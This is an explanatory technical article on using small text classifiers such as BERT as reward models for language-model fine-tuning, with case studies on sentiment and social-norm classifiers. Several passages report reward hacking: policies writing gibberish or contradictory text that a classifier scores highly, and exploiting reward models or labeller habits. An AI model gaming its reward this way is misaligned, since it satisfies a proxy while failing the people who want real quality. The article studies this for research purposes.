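# Small encoder classifiers such as BERT as reward models, and when an existing classifier is enough

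## How a text classifier becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to write the kind of text they want, such as text that is polite, accurate, or free of abuse. This later stage needs a score for every output the model produces during training. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual for a common piece of training software, describes a benchmark run of a million outputs on a fairly small model. Few teams could pay people to grade that many, so developers use a second model, called the reward model. It takes a text, or a prompt and a response together, and returns one score. Training then adjusts the language model, called the policy in this setting, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

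The usual reward model is a large language model. A text classifier is a small network that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative or toxic and neutral, and it needs much less compute. It already computes a score for each class, so a developer can use it as a reward model by passing that score to the training software. Sometimes a developer can use an off-the-shelf classifier, one that someone else built for another purpose, without changing it. Otherwise the developer has to collect labels for the target behaviour and train a custom classifier, which takes time and money.

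### Encoders and decoders

Most of these classifiers, and nearly all current language models, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then updates the vectors with information from other tokens.

In a decoder such as GPT, Llama or Qwen, each token draws only on the tokens to its left, which allows the decoder to generate text one token at a time. In an encoder, each token draws on the whole text. An encoder therefore can't learn by predicting the next word, because that word is already part of its input. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead chose 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides.

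A BERT classifier puts a special marker token at the front of every text and uses that token's final vector as a summary of the whole text. A linear head then computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries for each class. The smaller BERT has vectors of 768 numbers, so a head for two classes adds only 1,536 weights to a network of 110 million. Training on labelled examples then adjusts the head and the network together.

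A response often makes sense only alongside its prompt. An encoder such as BERT can take both as one sequence, with a separator between them, so that each word of the response can draw on each word of the prompt. For example, *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) trains a classifier to find the sentiment of a text towards one thing it mentions. The input is the text, a separator and the name of the thing. The encoder is ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT, and the head maps the summary vector to five sentiment classes. Training takes three passes over the data.

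A decoder can do the same job with nearly the same parts. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the standard design, in which a linear head takes the last token's vector and outputs a single number. The head uses the last token because a decoder processes text from left to right, so only that token's vector can contain information from the entire text.

In practice, the two differ in size. BERT came in versions with 110 and 340 million parameters. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT in versions with 149 and 395 million, and compared it with encoders of up to about 435 million. A policy typically has billions of parameters, and one with 7 billion is about 18 times as large as the bigger ModernBERT. Older encoders were also limited to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, while ModernBERT accepts 8,192,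 enough for most chat responses together with their prompts. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) presents even smaller encoders, an English one with 31 million parameters and one with 61 million that covers 46 languages.

A small encoder can classify text better than a larger decoder. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compares encoders and decoders trained in pairs on the same data with the same recipe, so that only the direction of attention and the training objective differ. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Training the decoders on the encoders' objective for another 50 billion tokens did not close the gap. The decoders were better at generating text.

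This is good evidence about classifiers of equal size, but a developer choosing a reward model doesn't have to choose between models of the same size. Decoders with tens of billions of parameters are widely available, but almost no encoders are that large. Weller and colleagues point out that models with 7 billion parameters or more top the public rankings for text representations.

When an encoder judges responses poorly, the head may also be part of the cause. The head receives only one summary vector, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites work showing that other tokens and earlier layers hold useful information which that vector lacks. For choosing the better of two responses, *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found the conventional head clearly worse than a fill-in-the-blank format, in which the encoder predicts a masked word that stands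 for the preferred response.

### Two kinds of label, two losses

A classifier's raw score for a class is called a logit and can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps the logit to a number between 0 and 1, which can be used as a probability. Training also requires a loss, which is large when the model's output disagrees with the label and small when it agrees.

Suppose first that each text carries its own label, t = 1 for neutral and t = 0 for toxic. If p is the classifier's probability that the text is neutral, the loss is binary cross-entropy:

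loss = −[ t · log p + (1 − t) · log(1 − p) ]

A text with p = 0.953 adds 0.05 to the loss if its label is neutral and 3.05 if its label is toxic, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lambert describes the same loss for reward models trained on answers marked right or wrong. It scores each answer separately, so training doesn't require a second answer for comparison.

Labels on single texts specify which class each text belongs to, independent of other texts. That is what a developer needs to stop a policy from producing insults. But the labels don't rank texts within a class. A brilliant reply, a dull one, and one that ignores the question can all be labeled "neutral". The classifier will still give them different probabilities. These reflect its confidence in the class, not how good or even how mild each reply is, but training on the score will treat the differences as differences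 in merit.

The other kind of label compares. A person gets two responses to one prompt, A and B, and marks the better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

If A is the preferred response, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where the sigmoid gives the model's probability that A is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. An ordinary two-class classifier applies the same sigmoid to the difference between two class scores for one text, whereas this loss applies it to the difference between the scores of two texts.

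A reward model can learn from comparisons how to rank responses, including fine distinctions between acceptable ones, but not how good a response is in absolute terms. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the preference probability unchanged, so a raw score of 4 means nothing by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added amount can even differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt, without changing any preference probabilities. A response that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. A comparison also can't show that both responses were bad. If A is a mild insult and B a vicious one, the label records only that A was preferred.

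According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the pairwise model also assumes that a single number captures quality, that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), that only the difference in scores matters, and that preferences are independent across pairs and unaffected by who did the labelling. Real judgements often violate these assumptions. However, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to choose among sampled outputs only needs to rank them correctly, and offers a simple classification loss as another way to learn that ranking. This is encouraging for developers who hope to use a classifier, provided it ranks outputs by the qualities they care about.

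### The objective and its optimum

If training did nothing except raise the score, the policy could end up repeating whichever phrase the classifier rates highest. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. Training tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

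where the average runs over responses that the policy itself produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]. It is zero when the two models agree and rises as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets the price of drifting; in Hugging Face's software it is 0.05 unless the user changes it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

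This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β, which equals the average of log[ π / (π₀ · exp(r/β)) ]. The expression π₀ · exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses need not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one. Call the result π*. What remains to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

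π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The ideal policy is the starting model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. For example, a prompt might have only two possible replies, a rude one with reward 0 that the starting model gives 90% of the time and a polite one with reward 1 that it gives 10% of the time. The polite reply's share rises to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

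The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability, whatever its score. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect, because the amount cancels against Z(x). It therefore does no harm here that a pairwise reward model has no fixed zero point. The scale of the reward does matter, because the reward enters the formula only through the ratio r/β.

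### Logit or probability

More than one of a classifier's outputs could serve as the reward r, such as the logit or the probability of the neutral class. Suppose a classifier gives one text a logit of 2 for neutral and −1 for toxic, and another text logits of 5 and −4. The probability of neutral is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, which is σ(3) = 0.953 for the first text and σ(9) = 0.9999 for the second. The texts differ by only 0.047 in the probability of neutral, but by 3 in the neutral logit.

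Under the formula for the optimum with β at 0.05, these gaps increase the odds of the second text over the first by a factor of about 2.6 if the reward is the probability, and by e^60, or roughly 10^26, if it is the logit. A larger β would shrink the logit's effect, but no single β makes the two rewards agree everywhere, because only the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. A policy trained on the probability has almost nothing left to gain once it reaches 0.99, while one trained on the logit keeps gaining from text that the classifier scores as more and more strongly neutral, whatever that text looks like. Researchers have tried both rewards when training language models against toxicity classifiers.

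Using the logit of one class as the reward has another problem. When a classifier has a separate logit for each class, its training loss depends only on the difference between them, so the logits can rise or fall together without changing the loss. A text with logits of 6 for neutral and 4 for toxic has a higher neutral logit than both texts above, yet its probability of being neutral is only 0.88. The difference between the logits avoids this problem and still does not flatten out as the probability approaches 1.

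### Three uses of one score

Reinforcement learning uses the score most directly. The policy writes a response, the classifier scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. PPO is the older common choice, while GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. The training software works with a score from any source. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* introduces its GRPO trainer with a toy reward that counts the different characters in a response, and a classifier's score can replace that count.

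The classifier can also label preference pairs before training, for use with DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO solves the optimum above for the reward, which gives β · log(π*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The pairwise loss can then be written using only the policy and the starting model, so the policy can learn from the pairs without a reward model in the training loop. In one of their experiments, the labels came from a public sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT. A version of GPT-2 wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews. Four continuations make six pairs, so the classifier labelled about 150,000 pairs, preferring the continuation with the higher probability of being positive in each. The labels record only which continuation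 scored higher, so a difference of 0.51 to 0.50 counts as much as one of 0.99 to 0.01. It also makes no difference whether the score is the probability or the difference of the logits, since both put texts in the same order.

Best-of-n does not train the policy. The policy generates n responses, the classifier scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Here too, only the order of the scores matters. The method stays close to the starting model, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. But every query requires generating n responses. Rafailov and colleagues saw the benefit level off between 64 and 128 samples, and they call the method impractical even for moderate n.

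### What the label has to mean

Distribution shift is one of two hazards common to all three uses. It is the difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and the texts it has to score. A classifier trained on forum comments has to score machine-written replies from the first step of policy training, and those replies keep changing as the policy changes.

Over-optimisation occurs when training or selection keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality the score is meant to measure stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it more strictly, as the range in which a higher score means lower true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in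 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports it for DPO and similar methods.

Even a classifier free of both hazards can be the wrong reward, because whether it can replace a custom one depends first on whether its label means what the trainer wants. In the film-review experiment, the label matched the aim by definition, since Rafailov and colleagues treated the sentiment classifier as the ground truth. Outside such an experiment, a developer might want cheerful stories but have a classifier trained to recognise favourable reviews, want civil conversation but have one trained to recognise comments that annotators found abusive, or want correct answers but have one trained to recognise sentences that follow from other sentences.

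## A review-sentiment classifier compared with 5,000 human judgments

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared an existing classifier with a reward model trained for the task. They wanted a language model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful way. They trained one policy on the score of a sentiment classifier for product reviews, and another on a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices. People who saw continuations from both preferred those from the policy trained with the reward model on 77% of the passages.

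### Two rewards for cheerful fiction

Both policies started from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that the researchers had first trained on books so that its output read like a novel. Each prompt was a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy added 24 more, a sentence or two.

The classifier was a transformer with 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, or about 19 million weights apart from its token embeddings. Ziegler and colleagues built it themselves and trained it on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews to predict which kind a review was. They don't state whether it read text in both directions, so it may not be an encoder in the strict sense. But like many sentiment classifiers that a developer could download, it was a small network that learned sentiment from reviews. The reward was its log odds, log[ p / (1 − p) ], where p is its predicted probability that the text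 is a positive review.

For the other reward, workers hired through the labelling company Scale AI saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. They were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood that the events implied, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. In an earlier version of the task, workers gave ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy's writing changed.

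The reward model gives each continuation a score r, and training raises the probability that the formula below assigns to the labeller's choice, y_b:

P(y_b is chosen) = exp( r(x, y_b) ) / [ exp( r(x, y₀) ) + exp( r(x, y₁) ) + exp( r(x, y₂) ) + exp( r(x, y₃) ) ]

With only two continuations, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With four, equal scores give each continuation a 25% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher than each of the others has a 71% chance. The network was a second copy of the 774-million-parameter language model with a new linear head. The researchers trained it for only one pass over the labels because they feared overfitting on so few.

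| | Classifier | Reward model fitted to human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6 layers, vectors of 512 numbers | 36 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers |
| Labelled texts | Amazon reviews | Continuations of fiction by the starting model |
| Question behind the label | Is this review positive? | Which of these four is the most positive and happy? |
| Reward | Log odds of "positive" | One score, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 |

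PPO then trained each policy on two million continuations, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the sentiment runs with human labels, the software adjusted the penalty's weight, β, after every batch to hold the KL divergence near 10. Over 24 tokens, a divergence of 10 means the trained policy gave each token it wrote, on average, about 1.5 times the probability the starting model would have given it.

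### What the labellers preferred

Ziegler and colleagues had each policy write two continuations per excerpt for 1,024 test excerpts. Three labellers picked the best of the four, and the majority decided which policy won. The policy trained on human choices won on 77% of the excerpts, and the classifier-trained policy won on the other 23%.

The random choice of excerpts adds an uncertainty of only about 3 percentage points either way. Training could add more, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies. The researchers considered this the largest source of variation but had no estimate of it, so they drew no error bars. The gap is wide enough that a second run would probably show one too, though the exact figure might change.

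The human-trained policy also beat the untrained GPT-2, on 88% of excerpts according to the paper's results table and 86% according to its introduction. The paper doesn't report a comparison between the classifier-trained policy and the untrained model, but if the win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model, the classifier-trained policy would have won about two-thirds of the time. On that rough estimate, training with the review classifier made the fiction more cheerful, but the improvement in log odds was less than half of that from training with human labels.

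Using more than 5,000 labels hardly helped. The policy trained on 5,000 choices won 48% of the time against one trained on 20,000, which is within the sampling error of a tie, and 10,000 choices gave a similar result. Performance fell only below 5,000, and the paper's conclusion gives an even lower requirement for sentiment, 2,500. Collecting fresh labels on the policy's own writing as it changed did not help either. A policy whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's continuations tied 50–50 with one whose reward model kept receiving new labels. Distribution shift was therefore not a serious problem on this task, although fresh labels did help when the researchers trained models to summarise articles.

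These 5,000 choices were noisy. When two labellers saw the same four continuations, they agreed on the best one 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. A reward model can still learn from such labels if the errors aren't all biased the same way, because they partly cancel over thousands of examples.

### The classifier in the labeller's place

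In another experiment in the paper, the classifier replaced the human labellers. A simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score, a reward model learned from those picks, and a policy trained on that reward model. The policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 picks to score nearly as high as a policy trained on the classifier directly. This seems at first to contradict the figure of 5,000, because imitating a small review classifier appeared to take more labels than learning what people preferred.

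The two numbers measure different things, however. The simulated experiment used a GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and a smaller network may need more examples. Its results were also measured more strictly, because the classifier gives every continuation an exact score that shows any shortfall, while people voting for the best of four can easily miss a small one. A developer who already has a suitable classifier would use its score directly anyway, rather than train a model to imitate it.

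Using the score directly can also lead a policy to write gibberish that the classifier rates highly. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the policy gave the same answer to every excerpt they printed: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's average log odds for this policy's output were about 8, or a 99.97% probability of a positive review. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varied output, produced different gibberish, full of phrases such as "Love this ride instantly".

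The classifier had learned to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and its training didn't require it to give nonsense a low score. The human-trained reward also needed the penalty. The researchers asked labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Why the classifier did worse

The paper prints each model's continuations of three random excerpts. The classifier-trained policy had learned to write like a satisfied customer. After a line of dialogue about a man named Paul Gibson, it wrote "I was really impressed with how he handled the board" and added that it was "a great story". In a tense scene between Ailia and Gunnar, it wrote "I love this whole room." The policy trained on human choices made the characters happy, usually by having someone smile. A form of the word "smile" occurs in seven of its nine samples, in two of the classifier-trained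 policy's nine, and in none of the untrained model's.

One possible reason is that the classifier learned from reviews, so it may have missed the happiness in a scene that contained none of the words customers use for praise. Another is that it had the wrong definition of "positive". A character can be delighted without anyone expressing an opinion about a product, and a review can praise a bleak novel, so even a classifier that scored reviews perfectly would give high scores to text the labellers had no reason to choose.

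These two explanations call for different remedies. If the classifier failed because it was trained on reviews, a sentiment classifier trained on fiction might have done well without any new labels. If it failed because positive sentiment isn't the same as a happy scene, the developer needs a classifier whose label means "happy scene", and more accurate review classifiers won't help. The experiment varied both the domain and the definition at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and both explanations predict a policy that writes like a customer.

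A bug in one run showed that the human-trained reward penalized sexually explicit text, which a review classifier would be unlikely to do. Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still wrote natural language. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt, because the labellers had followed the instruction to mark such text down. But the researchers don't report how often explicit text decided a comparison between the two policies, so this penalty may have contributed little to the 77%.

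The human-trained reward model also had nearly 40 times as many transformer-layer weights as the classifier, and it had already learned from a large body of web text and fiction. The researchers did not train the large model on Amazon reviews or the small one on the 5,000 choices, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the network. The result is evidence against reusing this review classifier for fiction, but it is only weak evidence of how well a compact classifier would do if it learned from labels for the task. The paper also gives no separate KL figure for the classifier-trained policy in the comparison, so the two policies may have drifted by different amounts.

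Finally, the same workforce that trained the winning policy also judged it. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a policy can succeed by exploiting the labellers' habits. In their summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries, which mostly copied whole sentences, to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with these judgments and suspected that labellers had saved time by looking for copied text.

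Something similar could have happened with sentiment if hurried labellers picked whichever continuation mentioned a smile. A researcher and a labeller chose the same continuation only 44% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 38% according to its main text. An independent group of judges might have found a smaller gap.

The result still applies to a developer who wants text that follows these instructions, since the labellers used the same ones to label the training data and to judge the output. For that purpose, the classifier was a poor replacement for human judgments, and 5,000 judgments were enough to get much better results.

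### Experiments that treat the classifier as the truth

Most later experiments with sentiment rewards don't use human judgments. In their film-review test of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used the same public classifier, siebert/sentiment-roberta-large-english, to label the preference pairs and to grade the trained policies.

Such a design can't show whether the classifier's scores match what people want. Suppose the classifier scored any review containing the word "masterpiece" too highly. A policy that learned to insert the word would get a higher score, and this would appear in the results as an improvement. Detecting the error would require comparing the classifier's scores with an independent judgment. Rafailov and colleagues did collect human judgments, but on summaries.

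The researchers had evidently looked at a classifier critically before they began. They chose a larger language model and a larger classifier because the default language model wrote poor text and the default classifier gave "somewhat inaccurate" rewards. They must have judged those rewards against some other standard, presumably their own reading. After they adopted the larger classifier as the ground truth, their sentiment measurements no longer included any such standard.

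The design is useful for comparing training algorithms. Because the classifier's score is exact and quick to compute, Rafailov and colleagues could make 22 training runs and grade each policy after every 100 steps, which would be impractical with human judges. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own score. Ziegler and colleagues had used their review classifier similarly, estimating the best possible reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r/β). PPO was still well short of that reward after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

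The best-known version of this setup is Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*. The small GPT-2 receives the first 2 to 8 tokens of a film review from the IMDb dataset and adds 4 to 16 more. The reward is the positive-class logit of a DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) trained to classify sentiment on the same dataset. Most of the settings come from the 2019 paper, and training takes about two hours on one graphics card. In the tutorial's final check on 16 openings, the average logit rises from 0.16 to 1.69, but these scores come from the same classifier that supplied the reward.

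The example has spread widely. Hugging Face's *Sentiment Tuning Examples* lists scripts for it, and trlX, another training library, includes the same task. *PPO-GPT2-IMDB*, a 2026 copy by the developer sarimahsan101, reports that the average probability of "positive" rose from 0.37 to 0.98. But the trained model may continue the opening "I would not recommend this movie because" with "it is entertaining, suspenseful and a fun ride!" The classifier gives this contradictory sentence a high score because the reward doesn't measure coherence.

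### Later tests with human judges

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) provides some of the missing human evidence for film reviews. The researchers trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier's score as the reward, again using IMDb reviews for both the classifier and the policy. Three people then rated each of 100 continuations per model for sentiment and coherence.

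| | Classifier's sentiment score | Human rating of sentiment | Human rating of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.49 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.60 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.84 | 4.36 | 3.16 |

The human raters and the classifier ranked the three models in the same order on sentiment. With the penalty, sentiment rose clearly, while the small fall in coherence could easily be due to chance. Without it, the raters judged the text to be far more positive, but coherence fell significantly, and the model produced stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the opening. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating.

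A small encoder can therefore raise perceived sentiment when it scores the kind of text it was trained on and its label matches the question the raters answer. This makes it less likely that the 2019 classifier failed only because it was small. But the 2022 film-review experiment included no policy trained on human choices, so it can't show how much better a custom reward would have done.

The researchers also made that comparison on a task in which a model has to write a sensible sentence using a given set of words. The ready-made reward was METEOR, a formula that measures how closely a sentence matches reference sentences. The custom reward was a model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human choices within 417 pairs of sentences. According to *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, people preferred the output of the policy trained with the custom reward in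 682 cases and the METEOR policy's in 587. That is 54%, a much narrower win than the earlier 77%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and ready-made rewards differ, but they suggest that the gain from custom labels varies a great deal.

Huang, Liu and von Werra partially replicated the original sentiment experiment in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). They rebuilt the 2019 code, substituted similar datasets for some original data that had been lost or corrupted, and obtained nearly identical learning curves for the policies trained on human labels. These curves show that the training process is reproducible, but they plot the reward model's score, and the replication included no new human votes on the classifier-trained policy.

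No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison, in which people judge the results of using a sentiment classifier and a human-trained reward on the same task. The nearest recent work, *Echo-N1* (2025), concerns conversation. It tested large language models as ready-made judges of whether replies sounded human and showed empathy, and found them unreliable at telling apart replies of similar quality. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models. One scored replies without the preceding conversation and did reasonably well when tested alone, but during reinforcement learning the policy exploited it by writing natural-sounding replies that ignored logical consistency. A version that also took the conversation into account balanced naturalness and consistency better, and the researchers considered it the only usable one.

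## A BERT classifier trained to recognise breaches of social norms

The review classifier in the 2019 sentiment experiment may have failed because its label didn't match what the researchers wanted. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, instead trained a BERT classifier on the behaviour they cared about, by having it recognise sentences that describe someone breaking a social norm. They compared its judgements with people's on sentences GPT-2 had written, and then used it to train GPT-2 to describe norm-breaking less often.

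### Labels from a children's comic

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, had already built a classifier from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the researchers could label actions by character. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, and labelled Gallant's actions normative (in keeping with social norms) and Goofus's non-normative. They replaced both names with pronouns so that the classifier couldn't learn to rely on them.

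After training on half of the sentences, BERT classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people given the same task matched the comic's labels 81.8% of the time. The classifier had probably learned some of the comic's style and particular standard of good manners, which would help it only on this test.

Frazier and colleagues then tried the classifier on two other kinds of story. One set came from *Plotto*, a 1920s book of plot ideas for writers, and the other contained science-fiction plot summaries from fan sites for series such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. Crowd workers labelled both sets.

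| | Always giving the commoner label | BERT trained only on the comic | BERT trained further on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 62% | 65.0% | 87.4% |

The paper doesn't report the first column, but it follows from the paper's precision and recall figures. On *Plotto*, the comic-trained classifier was right no more often than a program that gave every sentence the same label. Its answers still correlated with the workers' labels, but its accuracy makes it look much better than it was. A little training on labelled sentences from the new source helped a great deal.

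Even the last column is probably optimistic, because the researchers discarded sentences on which the workers disagreed. This removed 345 of 900 sentences from *Plotto* and 355 of 800 from the science-fiction set. A reward model has to score every sentence the policy writes, including ambiguous ones.

### A penalty inside the loss

A language model's usual loss for a sentence is an average over its words, and it is small when the model gave the correct words a high probability. Peng and colleagues multiplied that average by a factor that depends on the classifier:

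loss(s) = (average word loss for s) × [ 1 + ρβ · (1 − C(s)) ]

Here C(s) is the classifier's output for sentence s, 1 for normative and 0 for non-normative, while ρ and β scale the penalty. The bracket equals 1 for a normative sentence, which leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, and 1 + ρβ for a non-normative one. If ρβ were 2, the loss for a non-normative sentence would triple.

The classifier reads finished text, so its output is a fixed number when the training software calculates how to adjust GPT-2. The bracket therefore makes the adjustment larger without changing its direction, which still comes from the word loss. Anyone copying the formula should check which words that loss treats as correct, because if they were the words of the offending sentence, tripling the loss would make GPT-2 more likely to write that sentence.

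In PPO, by contrast, the score also determines the direction. The algorithm first estimates an advantage, A, which is how much better or worse an output did than expected. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If q is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update, PPO maximises

average of min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

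where clip holds q between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage brings none once its probability has fallen by 20%. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that without such a limit the updates would be excessively large.

PPO also usually needs more components. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it relies in practice on a learned value function to estimate the advantage. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also lists a frozen copy of the starting model, which is used to compute the KL penalty. The formula from Peng and colleagues has no clip or KL penalty, and only its word loss favours fluent text. It therefore takes less compute but gives the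 developer fewer ways to keep training stable. When Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tried a similar loss on agents that play text games, in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, the agents "generally struggled to converge". Those agents weren't language models, so this is only weak evidence against using the loss on GPT-2.

### Checking the classifier on GPT-2's own sentences

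A classifier that judges human-written stories well may still misjudge GPT-2's imitations of them, so Peng and colleagues had crowd workers label sentences generated by GPT-2. The classifier agreed with the workers on 81% to about 90% of the sentences, depending on the type of story. This was only a few points below its accuracy on the original human-written stories.

The classifier trained on the comic didn't transfer to ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories, although both are about everyday life. The researchers had to collect new labels for ROCstories. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a classifier will work on new text just because the subject is similar.

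Agreement of 81% to 90% was high enough for the training to have an effect, but a classifier with that accuracy can still wrongly penalise many sentences. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time on both normative and non-normative sentences, and 27 of every 100 sentences that the policy writes are non-normative. The classifier would flag about 23 of those 27, along with about 11 of the 73 normative ones, so about a third of the penalties would be wrong. If training then reduced the non-normative share to 18%, almost half of the penalties would be wrong at the same accuracy, because there would be fewer real breaches to find.

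### Before and after training

People, rather than the classifier used in training, judged the results.

| | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 58% | 23% | 60% |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 33% |

The percentages for ROCstories and *Plotto* come from only about 50 sentences each. On ROCstories, the number of non-normative sentences fell from about 31 to about 12, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18 to 52 percentage points. The drop on *Plotto* was about ten sentences, which is borderline significant. The researchers would have needed around 165 sentences from each model to distinguish the nine-point drop on science fiction from chance.

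The evidence that the method works is therefore strong for ROCstories and suggestive for the other two. *Plotto* unsurprisingly remained the worst. In the book's theory of storytelling, conflict arises when a purpose meets an obstacle, and a model that imitates such plots will keep writing about people who cheat and betray one another.

### Sentiment and toxicity as substitutes

C(s) can come from any classifier that separates wanted sentences from unwanted ones. Peng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with C(s) from a sentiment classifier and, separately, from a toxicity classifier. Both kinds are easy to download, so if either could replace the normative classifier, much less text would need labelling.

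Their evidence suggests that sentiment is a poor proxy for normativity. When they compared sentiment and normativity labels on the same sentences, the two conflicted 46.92% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the sentiment labels were replaced by coin flips.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, tested the substitution on the comic by running a popular DistilBERT sentiment classifier from Hugging Face, unchanged, on 555 held-out texts. It labelled 62.46% of them correctly, compared with 94.05% for a BERT trained on the comic and 93.69% for a DistilBERT trained the same way. The small gap between the two trained models suggests that the sentiment classifier's size wasn't the problem. The sentiment classifier's accuracy was close to the 61.4% that Frazier and colleagues got from a BERT with no training on the comic.

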